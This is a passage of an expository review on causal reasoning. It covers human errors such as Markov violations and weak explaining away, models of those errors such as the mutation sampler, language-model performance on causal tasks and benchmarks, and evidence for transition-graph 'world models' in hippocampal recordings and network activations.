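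People might do better if they had seen how often things happen instead of reading a description. Rottman and Hastie (2015) examined this possibility in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?* Later evidence suggests that experience is not enough to correct the errors. In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024) showed people 32 cases from a collider in which the effect never occurred without at least one of its two causes. Given that the effect occurred, the probability of the first cause should be 71%, rising to 100% if the second cause was absent and falling to 60% if it was present. On average, people raised their answer by less than half a point when the second cause was absent and by about 5 points when it was present. So they failed to explain away at all, even though simple elimination gives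 the answer when the second cause is absent.

### Judging from a few imagined cases

Davis and Rehder propose that people do have the right graph but use it in a way that produces these errors. In their model, the mutation sampler, you answer a question by imagining particular cases and counting them. It works like this:

1. Start with a case in which everything is present or everything is absent, since such a case obviously fits the arrows.
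2. Consider changing one variable, picked at random.
3. If the changed case is more probable according to the graph, move to it. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise count the old case again.
4. Stop after a dozen or so cases, and answer from the counts.

In the earlier example of the blown fuse and the power cut, each cause has a strength of 0.8 and a prior of 0.5, and the leak is 0.1. You might start by imagining a blown fuse, a power cut and darkness, a case with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.964 = 0.241. You then consider the same case without the power cut, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.205. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 0.85, so you will probably move to the second case. If you do, and next consider a case where the fuse is fine too and the lights are out for some other reason, the probability is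 only 0.025. The ratio is now 0.12, so you will probably stay and count the case with only the blown fuse again.

To judge the probability of a blown fuse given that the lights are out, you take all the imagined cases with darkness and work out the share that also have a blown fuse. With an unlimited number of cases, this method would give exactly the right answers. But short runs contain too many cases like the ones they started with. In this example, cases with everything present or everything absent should make up 47% of the total, but they make up 56% of an average run of 12. The effect on the answers is as follows, averaging over many runs:

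| Probability of a blown fuse | Exact answer | 12 cases | 4 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut, lights not yet seen | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| No power cut, lights not yet seen | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Power cut, lights out | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| No power cut, lights out | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Someone using this method would therefore commit a Markov violation, because the first two answers differ when they should be equal. They would also explain away too little. With 12 cases they would explain away by 0.28 instead of 0.35, and with 4 cases by less than half the right amount. For the same reason, the model predicts Markov violations for chains and common causes. It also predicts the small mistake about the histamine injections.

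### Tests of the mutation sampler

Davis and Rehder fitted the sampler to published data from 690 people in 19 experimental conditions. It fit better than the exact graph in all of them, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. It also fit better in 21 of 25 conditions from experiments in which a total of 1,044 people sorted things into categories. Removing any of its main assumptions made the overall fit worse. However, they had designed the sampler partly to explain these errors, so correct predictions of new results are stronger evidence for it than these fits.

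In a new test, Davis and Rehder taught 120 students either a collider or a common cause, then gave each student 50 pennies to distribute among the eight combinations of three variables according to how often each should occur. Students who had learned the collider put more coins on the combinations with everything present or everything absent than the exact graph predicts. They also distributed the coins as if the two causes tended to occur together, which violates the Markov condition. Students who had learned the common cause made the corresponding violation, but in their case the exact graph fitted better than the competing model once that model was penalized for its extra parameter.

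Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, used the model to predict when Markov violations should disappear. He taught 112 students a graph with four variables, in which X causes Y1 and Y2, and each of these affects Z. If every cause makes its effect more likely, a case with every variable present fits all four arrows, and so does a case with every variable absent. If Y1 instead prevents Z while Y2 still causes it, no case fits all four arrows. People then have no obvious case to imagine first, and without a biased starting point they should make no systematic errors.

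The results matched this prediction. Given X, the two Ys should be independent, but students' answers about one Y shifted by an average of 9.6 points depending on the other when all four causes were positive, and by only 2.5 points when one was preventive. In the preventive conditions, the exact graph fitted slightly better than the sampler. This does not count against the sampler, because without a biased start it only approximates the exact graph.

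This is good evidence against some other explanations. For example, if students assumed a hidden influence on both Ys, it's unclear why changing the arrow between Y1 and Z should make it go away. But the result doesn't prove that people sample. A cruder reasoner who thinks Y1 and Y2 go together because of X, and are opposed because of Z, might also treat them as unrelated.

The time-pressure experiments by Kolvoort and colleagues are harder to explain with the sampler. If errors come from imagining too few cases, less time should make them worse. Participants had 6, 9 or 20 seconds per question. The average error was larger with 6 seconds (14.5 points) than with 20 (12.6), but Markov violations and weak explaining away stayed the same. For chains and common causes, the evidence against any effect of the deadline was very strong. A second experiment, run online, gave the same result. Time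 pressure did lead people to give more cautious answers near 50%, at least in the first experiment. In the second, where people also rated their confidence, cautious answers went with low confidence, but the two main errors mostly did not.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, Kolvoort and colleagues excluded anyone whose answers were off by more than 18 points on average, which removed 15 of the 41 people in the first experiment and 20 of the 37 in the second. They set this rule in advance, but it means the findings apply to people who were fairly good at the task. Second, people may stop after a dozen cases however much time they have, and six seconds may be enough for a dozen. The sampler could then still be right, but deadlines of this length couldn't test it.

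The spread of answers is another problem. To judge the probability of one variable given the other two, you need to have imagined at least one of two particular cases, and ideally both. In an example from Kolvoort, Temme and van Maanen (2023), *The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments*, only 18% of runs of 12 cases include both. All the other runs give an answer of exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. People often say 50%, but they avoid 0% and 100%. The revised model in that paper combines the counts with a prior expectation about the answer, which removes the false peaks at those two values. This seems like a reasonable fix, but it also makes the model more flexible.

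The original sampler doesn't extend easily to counterfactuals either. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues asked 47 students about hormones in mice, including what would probably have been true of a particular mouse if one of its hormones had been absent. The most obvious extension of the sampler, which starts from the actual mouse, was the best of four models for only about 10% of the students. Another version, which samples the unseen background conditions instead, did about as well as the leading existing model. About a fifth of the students were best described as ignoring the actual mouse and answering as if the question were about mice in general.

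### Doubting the graph

Another possibility is that people reason correctly, but from a different graph than the one the experimenter had in mind. Danks suggested that people add causes of their own to the graph. In 2013, Park and Sloman tested a similar idea and found that people violated the Markov condition mainly when a common cause produced its two effects through the same mechanism.

Suppose your boiler heats two radiators. If the boiler is on but the kitchen radiator is cold, you might reasonably suspect the pump and expect the bedroom radiator to be cold too. This inference violates the Markov condition if the graph contains only the boiler and the radiators, but not if it also includes the pump. If the boiler's other effect were a light on its control panel, you could infer much less about the light from a cold radiator.

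People need not be convinced that something is missing. Marchant, Puebla and colleagues, in *Rationally uncertain*, explain both errors by supposing that people are reasonably unsure about the causal model they have been given. Chaigneau, Marchant and Rehder (2026), in *Breaking the chains of independence*, similarly suggest that people weigh several causal models at once. (This is the same Rehder who helped to invent the mutation sampler.)

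In the fuse example, a little doubt about the graph is enough to make correct reasoning look wrong. Suppose you are 80% confident in the graph you were taught, but think there is a 20% chance that a power cut always blows the fuse and nothing else does. Before you see the lights, hearing of a power cut should raise your probability of a blown fuse from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and hearing that there is no power cut should lower it to 0.4. Once you know that the lights are out, the probability should be 0.64 if there is a power cut and 0.85 if there is not, so you explain away by 0.21 instead of 0.35. These answers are correct given your doubt, but an experimenter who marks them against the original graph will record a Markov violation and weak explaining away.

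These answers closely resemble those from a run of 12 imagined cases, so it would be hard to distinguish the two theories using judgments about the fuse.

### What judgments can show about the head

The experiments rule out the simple theory that people only store which things tend to occur together. If that were all they stored, they would have no reason to treat observed histamine differently from injected histamine, and children would have no reason to change their minds about a block that isn't on the box. People must be using some information about the direction of causes.

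It's less clear that people have stored this information as a graph. In Rehder and Waldmann's experiment the diagram was on the screen throughout, and Rehder's 2025 study also kept the causal relations in view. These studies show how people use a graph in front of them, which is weaker evidence about what they store in memory. The experiments with children and aliens give better evidence about memory, because the participants had to work out the causes for themselves.

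The average answers also depend on both what people have stored and how they use it. In the mutation sampler, people have an accurate graph but use it imprecisely, whereas in the theory of doubt they have several graphs and calculate from them without error. Researchers can learn more by looking at more than averages. For example, Rehder points out that the sampler predicts different answers from the same person to logically equivalent questions, because each run of imagined cases is different. In another study, Kolvoort and colleagues found that these differences between runs explained the variation better than unsteady hands or misread questions did.

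But even strong evidence that people reason by sampling would not show that they represent causes as a graph. At each step, the sampler needs only the probability of one case relative to another. A graph can supply that, but so can a table of probabilities, or perhaps a good memory for similar cases.

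## Language models given the same causal reasoning tasks

Language models can also answer Rehder and Waldmann's collider questions, because everything except the diagram is text. Hanna Dettki, working with Rehder and others, put the questions to four models in February 2025 and to many more in two later studies. Each study compared the models' answers with those of the 48 students.

### The prompts

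Each prompt contains what the students learned about one field, followed by an observation and a single question. In the sociology version, for example, the observation might be that mobility and urbanisation are low, and the question might be how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that interest in religion is also low. There is no slider starting at 50. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to zero so that the answers would be reproducible.

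A model might do well on such questions just because it has learned a lot about cities and religion. So in February 2026, Dettki and colleagues added a version with random strings for names, in which high "u8jzPde0Ig" causes weak "epfJBd0Kh8". They also padded some prompts with irrelevant text, either dummy Latin or sentences from one of the other fields. They asked for each answer both as a bare number and after step-by-step reasoning. Combining these three choices gives eight conditions.

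### Fewer of the human mistakes

The four models that Dettki and colleagues tested in February 2025 were already a mixed group:

| Model | Rank correlation with people | Explaining away | Independence of the causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | More than people | Nearly respected |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | Most of all | Small violation, in the opposite direction to people's |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | None | Worse violation than people's |
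| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | None | Worse violation than people's |

(The rank correlation is 1 if a model and the students put the questions in the same order from least to most probable, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.)

Newer models mostly behave like the top half of this table. In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, Dettki (2025) tested 30 models, counting some models more than once on different settings. Of these, 27 explained away, and 24 did so more than people, who scored 0.09. Eight violated the Markov condition by more than 5 points when they answered directly. Step-by-step reasoning helped most of these eight, but it made some models worse, including Claude 3.5 Haiku.

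Step-by-step reasoning also made the weaker models' answers more like people's. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rank correlation with people's answers rose from 0.34 to 0.85, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's without step-by-step reasoning. No model scored much higher. We should expect some limit on the correlation, because a model that follows the graph correctly can't reproduce the students' mistakes.

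In the 2026 study, irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models and led to more Markov violations, though still fewer than people commit. Step-by-step reasoning largely restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight conditions, even with nonsense names. Nobody has given the altered prompts to people, so we don't know whether the irrelevant text would confuse them as well.

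All of these questions concern colliders, and none of the models I have named so far came out in 2026.

### Causes nobody mentioned

Language models may also interpret the question differently from people. Dettki and colleagues fitted the noisy-OR's two causal strengths and its leak, which represents unmentioned causes, to each model's answers, then subtracted the leak from the average strength. The difference is 1 for a reasoner who assumes the stated causes always produce the effect and ignores all other causes. Most models score higher than people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores close to 1.

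This affects how much explaining away is correct. Suppose each cause has a prior probability of 0.5 and a strength of 0.95, and the leak is 0.05. Given the effect, the probability of one cause is 0.95 if the other cause is absent and 0.51 if the other cause is present. The correct amount of explaining away is the difference, 0.44. If the strength is instead 0.5 and the leak is 0.4, the two probabilities become 0.64 and 0.55, and the correct amount is only 0.09, the same as the human figure.

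So the gap between models and people isn't in itself evidence that the models reason better. The students may have correctly assumed that social mobility has many causes. That can't fully explain their answers, because their explaining away was also weaker than the graph that best fitted those answers predicts, and no leak can explain a Markov violation. Still, the prompts don't specify whether to consider unmentioned causes, which it is usually right to ignore in an exam but often wrong to ignore in a hospital.

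### Predicting the eleventh answer from the other ten

Researchers can also use the fitted causal Bayes nets to explain and predict a model's behaviour without looking inside it. The simpler version has three parameters: the leak, one strength shared by both causes, and one prior shared by both. The other has four because each cause gets its own strength.

In the example of the blown fuse and the power cut, three answers are enough to determine the other eight. A model might put the probability that the lights will be out at 10% if neither has happened and 82% if there is only a power cut. It might also put the probability of a blown fuse at 50% if there is a power cut and nobody has looked at the lights. These answers fix the leak at 0.1, the strength at 0.8 and the prior at 0.5, and the rest follow from the graph. For example, the model's probability of a blown fuse should be 89% if the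 lights are out and there is no power cut.

Real answers never fit the model exactly, so the researchers choose the parameters that give the smallest squared error on ten of the tasks and use them to predict the eleventh. They do this eleven times, leaving out a different task each time. They score the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average answer.

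In Dettki's December 2025 study, the median R² was 0.933 for direct answers and 0.941 with step-by-step reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.99. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest score for direct answers, 0.28, but no model scored below 0.69 with step-by-step reasoning.

That is impressive for three or four numbers. They also partly explain the models' behaviour. A model with strong causes and a low leak should explain away strongly, and the models that did so without Markov violations had leaks of at most 0.1 and strengths of at least 0.75.

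However, the students had an R² of 0.937 despite their Markov violations, which no Bayes net for a collider can reproduce. The R² stays high because these violations are small compared with the differences between questions. A model can therefore have a high R² and still miss the errors that psychologists use to work out how people reason.

In the February 2025 study, Dettki and colleagues also tested a different theory, the mutation sampler. It fit the answers of three of the four models better than the Bayes net did, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. The exception was GPT-4o. For the other three, the best fit assumed only two to four imagined cases. A reasoner who stopped that early would give quite different answers from one run to the next, but the researchers had set the models up to give the same answer every time. These models were therefore probably not literally sampling,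 even though the sampler fit their answers better.

The fits do not show what happens inside the model. Its activations might contain something that corresponds to the leak and the strengths, or training might have produced a separate way of answering each type of question, with answers that happen to be consistent. A model that reasons step by step may write out the calculation, but the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

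### Unfamiliar questions and easy shortcuts

Researchers who use benchmarks, large sets of questions with known answers, have often been less impressed. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that models can retrieve causal knowledge but can't work out something new. They built a benchmark from BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024, after the training data for the four models they tested ended. Claude 3 Opus scored 99% on COPA, a benchmark from 2011 or earlier, but 76% on the easier set of new questions and 69% on the harder set. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 95%, 73% and 67% on the same three sets.

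I don't think a drop in scores on the new questions shows what it is meant to show, because they may be harder as well as newer. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them, and for the harder set it also made up false causal claims to serve as wrong answers.

A cleaner test keeps the question and changes only the words. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) does this by replacing names like "smoking" with X1 and X2 in CLadder, a 2023 benchmark in which a program generates yes-or-no questions from causal graphs and probabilities. On questions about interventions, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points for five small models and 6.7 points for nine large ones, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. So familiar words help, but the models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, which is also when irrelevant text did the most harm in Dettki's tests.

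Yu and Zhou found larger drops, of 29.6 and 18 points, on two benchmarks of common-sense questions when they replaced every noun with a placeholder such as X1. A person probably couldn't say why X1 broke without knowing whether X1 was a window or a promise.

By 2026 the scores on CLadder itself looked excellent. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated nearly 10,000 new questions with the CLadder program. GPT-4 (2023) got 71% right. GPT-5.5 (April 2026), with reasoning switched on, got 95% right overall and 98% on the questions about explaining away.

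Clarke and colleagues then showed how little these scores prove:

- A random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, got 87% overall and 92% on explaining away. It used only crude features of the question, such as its length, the first two probabilities and whether it contained the word "increase".
- Removing the background conditions and the description of the graph cost five leading models only 0.6 to 4.2 points.
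- With some or all of the probabilities removed, so that nobody could calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.
- On one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

They conclude that the models have most likely seen CLadder questions in training and learned patterns in the program's output. The first three results do show that many of the questions can be guessed, but some of their own figures count against the idea that the models learned these particular shortcuts. Switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 76% to 92%, and it's unclear why a memorised shortcut would need so much reasoning. CLadder also has a type of question where the right answer depends only on whether the wording is positive or negative. The random forest got all of these right, and a model that had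 learned the program's patterns should have learned this one, but GPT-5.6 Sol, another 2026 model, got 70% with reasoning.

Clarke and colleagues also tried a newer benchmark, CounterBench, which asks counterfactual questions about abstract variables. Every GPT model scored between 48% and 53%, where chance is 50%, and reasoning didn't help. But the random forest scored 79%, so many of the answers can be predicted from the wording there too. I would want to know why the models failed before drawing a strong conclusion.

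### Are language models "causal parrots"?

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known sceptical argument. Passive data alone generally can't determine which causal graph is correct, and a language model learns from text it did nothing to produce, so its ability to answer causal questions needs explaining.

Their explanation is that the training text already contains the answers. A scientist might learn that altitude affects temperature by collecting measurements from many mountains and cities, but a language model can get the same fact from Wikipedia. They describe the text as coming from a "meta" causal model, whose variables are facts about other causal models, so correlations between words can carry information about interventions. They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is because the fact was in its training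 data and repeating it was the best prediction.

They admit that proving this would be close to impossible, because it would require tracing the facts back through the training data, so they tested performance instead. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 got 9 right, and all 20 when given a few worked examples. GPT-4 got all 20 right without examples, though an earlier version of the questions was already online and may have been in its training data.

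The results with nonsense names count against a literal reading of the conjecture. No website reports that high u8jzPde0Ig causes weak epfJBd0Kh8, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the right kind of conclusions from that statement. The model may well have read plenty of other problems with the same structure, but applying an old pattern to new variables is much of what we usually mean by reasoning.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply to an earlier version of the parrots paper. They point out that passive data can include records of other people's experiments, from which a learner could learn how to experiment. To test this, they trained a small neural network to imitate an expert working with five variables, A to E. In each episode, the expert intervened on every variable to discover the graph, then chose the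 best intervention for raising a particular variable. In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then gave the network new graphs in which D was the strongest influence on E. The network carried out its own experiments, discovered the connection and raised E nearly as much as possible. It also matched the expert's choices better than simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value.

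This refutes the claim that passive training can only produce a store of causal facts, but it doesn't show that ordinary language models learn such strategies. Lampinen and colleagues got the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla to apply a strategy to new cases, but only with worked examples and explanations in the prompt. Simply adding more experiments to the training data doesn't help either. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) describes invented worlds where the correlation between two variables is negative but the causal effect is positive. Raising the share of interventional data from zero to 100% did not steadily improve models' accuracy on the direction of the effect.

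*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) had adults and language models choose which objects to test on a version of the blicket box. Both had more trouble learning that the box needs two objects together than learning that any one of several objects can activate it. Some models came close to human accuracy, but they often explored less efficiently than people did.

A model that only repeats what it has read should struggle most in a world where those facts are useless. For *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) built simulated greenhouses, hospital wards and data centres in which something has gone wrong. Each has about 25 controls with randomly assigned causal roles, so knowing about real greenhouses is little help. A model can run 15 experiments before it recommends a repair. To pass, it must recommend a repair that achieves at least 90% of the possible improvement and give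 a mostly correct account of the causes.

In results from October 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of these worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Recitation does not easily explain Astra's score. But a model can answer causal questions well and still be poor at deciding what to investigate. In a separate test with simple, clearly posed questions, where models could also gather data, Opus 5.5 got 98% right and Astra 62%.

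All three models did worst, or nearly so, when two independent causes each accounted for part of the damage. Astra found a working repair in 6% of these worlds, Opus in 2% and Sol in none. The damage here is a collider with both causes present, and an agent that overdid explaining away would stop looking after finding one cause. Nobody has tested whether this is why the models failed.

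## Graphs found in brain recordings and in network activations

Causal questions test what people and language models can work out but not what they have stored, so researchers have also looked for graphs in recordings of brain cells and in neural network activations. Most of the graphs they have found show which situation follows which rather than what causes what.

### A map of what comes next

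A transition graph has a node for each state the world can be in, and an arrow from each state to every state that can come next. A street map is an example, since you are at one junction at a time and the streets show where you can go from there. In a causal graph, each node is a variable, and all the variables have values at once. The causal graph of the fuse, the power cut and the lights has three nodes, while a transition graph of the same house has eight, one for each combination of their values.

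A transition graph can correctly predict what comes next without showing what causes it. Migraines often follow Cheryl's banana breakfasts, so a graph of her mornings would have a strong arrow from the banana to the migraine, even if a hidden cause led to both. Labelling the arrows with actions doesn't fix this, because eating a banana is already an action. Labelling does help when the actions are unrelated to any hidden cause of what happens next. If an animal wanders at random, for example, the graph can correctly predict where a left turn leads.

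It is hard to learn such a graph when different places look the same. George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021), in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, deal with this by giving each sensation several copies, or clones, each with its own arrows. Suppose you only ever experience two sequences, A–C–E and B–C–D, equally often. With a single node for C, the graph has arrows from C to both D and E, so it wrongly treats A–C–D as likely. With two clones, C1 and C2, the algorithm can learn the difference:

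1. Start with slightly uneven probabilities. Say A leads to C1 with probability 0.6 and to C2 with 0.4, B does the reverse, and both clones lead to D or E with probability 0.5.
2. For each sequence, work out how likely it is that each clone was the one involved. For A–C–E, the answer is 0.6 for C1.
3. Count the transitions, weighted by these answers, and reset the probabilities to match. C1 now leads to E with probability 0.6.
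4. Repeat from step 2.

In the second round, C1 is favoured both by the arrow from A and by its own arrow to E, so its share of A–C–E rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. In the next three rounds it rises to 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998. C1 has come to mean "C after A". (If the starting probabilities had been exactly even, the clones would never have separated.)

The full algorithm includes actions. The probability of a series of sensations x and actions a is a sum over every sequence of clones z that matches the sensations:

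P(x, a) = Σ P(z1) × P(a1, z2 | z1) × P(a2, z3 | z2) × …

George and colleagues tested this on a simulated room with 48 places but only four colours. After a random walk of 50,000 steps, the algorithm had recovered the layout, even though the actions were given only as code numbers that didn't show which one meant "go north". It could also reuse the map of one room in another with the same shape. After 20 steps along the edge of the second room, it found shortcuts through places it had never visited. It did worse in a large empty room, where it couldn't distinguish some places in the middle.

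This model also has a causal graph in the ordinary sense. Your location affects what you see and do, and your location and action together affect your next location. That graph is the same for every room, and the map of a particular room is in the rule that relates your location and action to your next location. So a researcher who finds a map in a brain has found something like one rule of a causal model rather than its graph.

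*The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a network that separates an environment's layout from its contents. One part of the network uses actions to keep track of location, and another remembers what was at each location. Training on many environments with the same structure teaches the first part general rules, such as that "uncle" leads to the same person as "father" followed by "brother". In a new environment, the network then only has to visit each place once, rather than try every route. In one illustration, 18 steps are enough to infer all 42 links. The clone algorithm is better suited to finding hidden states within a single confusing environment. George and colleagues add that the clone algorithm, unlike the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, can plan a route to any goal chosen later.

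### People and mice

Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017), in *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, looked for a transition graph that people had learned without knowing it. On the first day, 23 people watched a long series of pictures of 12 objects and pressed a button to show which way round each object was. The order was a random walk on a graph, so only linked objects could follow each other. The next day, they saw seven of the objects in random order while in a brain scanner.

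A brain region usually responds less to something if it has just responded to something similar. In the entorhinal cortex, which adjoins the hippocampus and is also important for navigation, the response to an object grew with the number of links between it and the previous object. When the researchers used these responses as distances to lay out the objects in two dimensions, the layout resembled the original graph. Distances in the layout had a correlation of 0.65 with the number of links between objects, and only 0.28% of randomly rewired graphs matched the layout that well.

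A different measure predicted the responses better than the number of links did. It counts every route between two objects but gives longer ones less weight:

A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

The table A has a 1 for each pair of linked objects and a 0 for every other pair, and Aⁿ counts the routes with n links between each pair. Two objects with a direct link and two routes of two links score 1 + 2/2 = 2, plus whatever the longer routes add. The measure also predicted how quickly a separate group of 26 people pressed the button, but the number of links didn't. Garvert and colleagues suggest that the region represents each object by what is likely to come after it.

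The responses did not reflect the direction of links, whereas links in a causal graph must have a direction. But the random walks could go either way along each link, so there was little direction to learn. Other studies support the basic finding. *Action information is integrated into entorhinal representations of conceptual space* cites several in which hippocampal signals reflect distance on a graph.

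In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) recorded thousands of hippocampal cells in each of 11 mice to track from day to day how the mice learned a graph. The mice ran along a virtual corridor with a water reward at either a near or a far spot. A pattern on the wall near the start showed which spot had the reward. The rest of the corridor looked the same in both kinds of trial and included several stretches of identical grey wall. The mice at first licked everywhere, then at both reward spots, and eventually only at the correct one.

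The cells' activity changed along with the licking. Early on, all the grey stretches produced similar activity. The mouse's cells first began to respond differently to the different stretches, then to the two versions (near trial and far trial) of the stretch before the far reward, and finally to the two versions of the stretch before the near reward. Activity at the start and end of the corridor stayed much the same on both kinds of trial, which makes sense because the mouse doesn't need to tell the trials apart there. The clone algorithm would treat a grey wall that means different things at different times in the same way.

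Sun and colleagues trained several models on the same task. Only the clone algorithm consistently separated the stretches in the same order as the mice did on average, though individual mice varied. Some other networks also ended up with separate states, but separated them in a different order. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, predicted the next sight accurately without separating the states, unless the training specifically rewarded separation. So a network can predict accurately without this kind of map.

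The researchers also lengthened the grey stretches for three of the mice. On far trials, the activity soon switched to the pattern for the stretch before the far reward, then jumped back when the near reward spot came into view. The cells apparently responded to where the mouse thought it was, not just to what it saw. This is good evidence for hidden states, but recordings alone can't show that the mouse relies on them. Showing that would require altering the activity and checking whether the mouse licks in the wrong place.

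### Othello, taxis and planets

The best-known search for a world model in a network used the board game Othello. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves. They then trained probes, which are small separate programs, to predict the contents of each square from the network's activations, and the probes worked well. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the results depended on whether the probes classified pieces as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

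A successful probe is evidence only of an association, as are the activations that predict refusal. Li's team therefore also changed the network's activations to see whether its moves changed accordingly.

Another common test is whether a network predicts legal moves. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how weak this test can be. In a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where a move is legal unless the column is full, a program that picks columns at random without any information about the board makes legal moves in over 99% of positions. The paper proves that a network that always predicts the exact set of legal next moves has recovered the whole transition graph (there are related proofs about capable agents), but *almost* correct predictions guarantee very little about whether it has recovered the graph.

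They propose two better tests. If two routes lead to the same place, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different places, it should find the continuations that are possible from one but not the other.

The researchers applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 junctions in their data. Nearly all of the predicted turns were valid, the routes were usually the shortest available, and the activations seemed to encode the taxi's location. But the transformers did badly on the new tests, and the street map reconstructed from their output had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A single wrong turn can add a false street, so the map may exaggerate a few errors, but the errors mattered in practice because the transformers' route planning broke down when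 the researchers introduced detours.

In a follow-up, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked what a network falls back on when it has to learn something new. They retrained Othello networks on small invented tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A network that thinks in terms of boards should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board, and usually different answers for different boards. Training on Othello had improved the first score for four of the five types of network, with no real change for the transformer. It had lowered the second score for all five. (An untrained network can get a high second score just by being erratic, so neither score means much alone.)

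The networks tended to group together boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers retrained a network to draw the board, its drawing often had some pieces wrong but the right legal moves. This is consistent with the probe results, because a network can encode the board and still not use that encoding for a new task. The finding also resembles Danks's point that people learn only as much structure as their task requires.

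The same paper tested a transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. The researchers then retrained it to predict the force on each planet and looked for the formula that best described its answers. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out the planet's distance from the sun.

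*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this failure came from how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the transformer started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training, its map of space was poor, which made it hard to compute a distance, let alone a force. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. Given a long history of positions, the transformer then fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did. When they restricted it to the last few positions, it developed representations of Newton's force.

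So the earlier result doesn't show that transformers can't learn physics. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they wanted and chose the short history to suit it. The two solutions also differ causally. If something knocks a planet off course, an ellipse fitted to its old positions predicts the wrong path, whereas the force law still works from the new position and velocity.

### Words arranged on a grid

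Language models can also pick up a transition graph from a prompt. In an experiment much like Garvert's, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid, took a random walk from word to word, and gave the resulting list to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They averaged the activations for each word and plotted them in the two dimensions in which they varied most. With a long enough list, the plot looked like the grid. To measure this, they added up the squared distances between the activations h of all linked words:

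E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

This total reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word. When the researchers instead arranged the days of the week in a ring in the wrong order, the usual order still dominated the activations, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth dimensions.

It's less clear that the model inferred a grid. Arditi argued in March 2026 that a simple copying mechanism, the induction circuit, explains the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how it works on the sequence ABCAB. One component copies information about each item to the next position, so the activations at C record that B came before it. When B appears again, a second component finds the C that followed B earlier and predicts C. This is enough to predict a valid neighbour in a random walk. The copying could also make neighbouring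 words' activations more alike, and so produce something like the grid without the model representing it as a whole.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, conclude that the model does both. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same words and found the two shapes in separate dimensions of the activations. They would expect simple copying to blend the shapes. Moving late activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt also made the model favour neighbours on the grid, including pairs that had never appeared together in the ring prompt. But those pairs could have appeared in the grid prompt, so copying might still explain the result. In their ring experiment, a version of Park's distance measure rose slightly with more context, from 0.785 to 0.828, when it should have fallen.

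Models often fail to use the grid, whatever produces it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "inert" if a probe can read it but it plays no part in the model's response. They tested four open models on similar walks. The models predicted the next word well when they continued the list, but did much worse when the list was in the user's message and they had to start a reply, even though the grid was just as clear in their activations.

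In a harder test, the models saw a walk and then up to ten examples of a rule, such as "name the word two steps down". The open models got at most about 40% right on the four-by-four grid. Some got over 75% when the prompt gave every word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason step by step, did better when the words were on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Given the coordinates, Gemini got nearly everything right. More recent models may do better, but among those tested, a model could have a map in its activations and still fail to navigate it.

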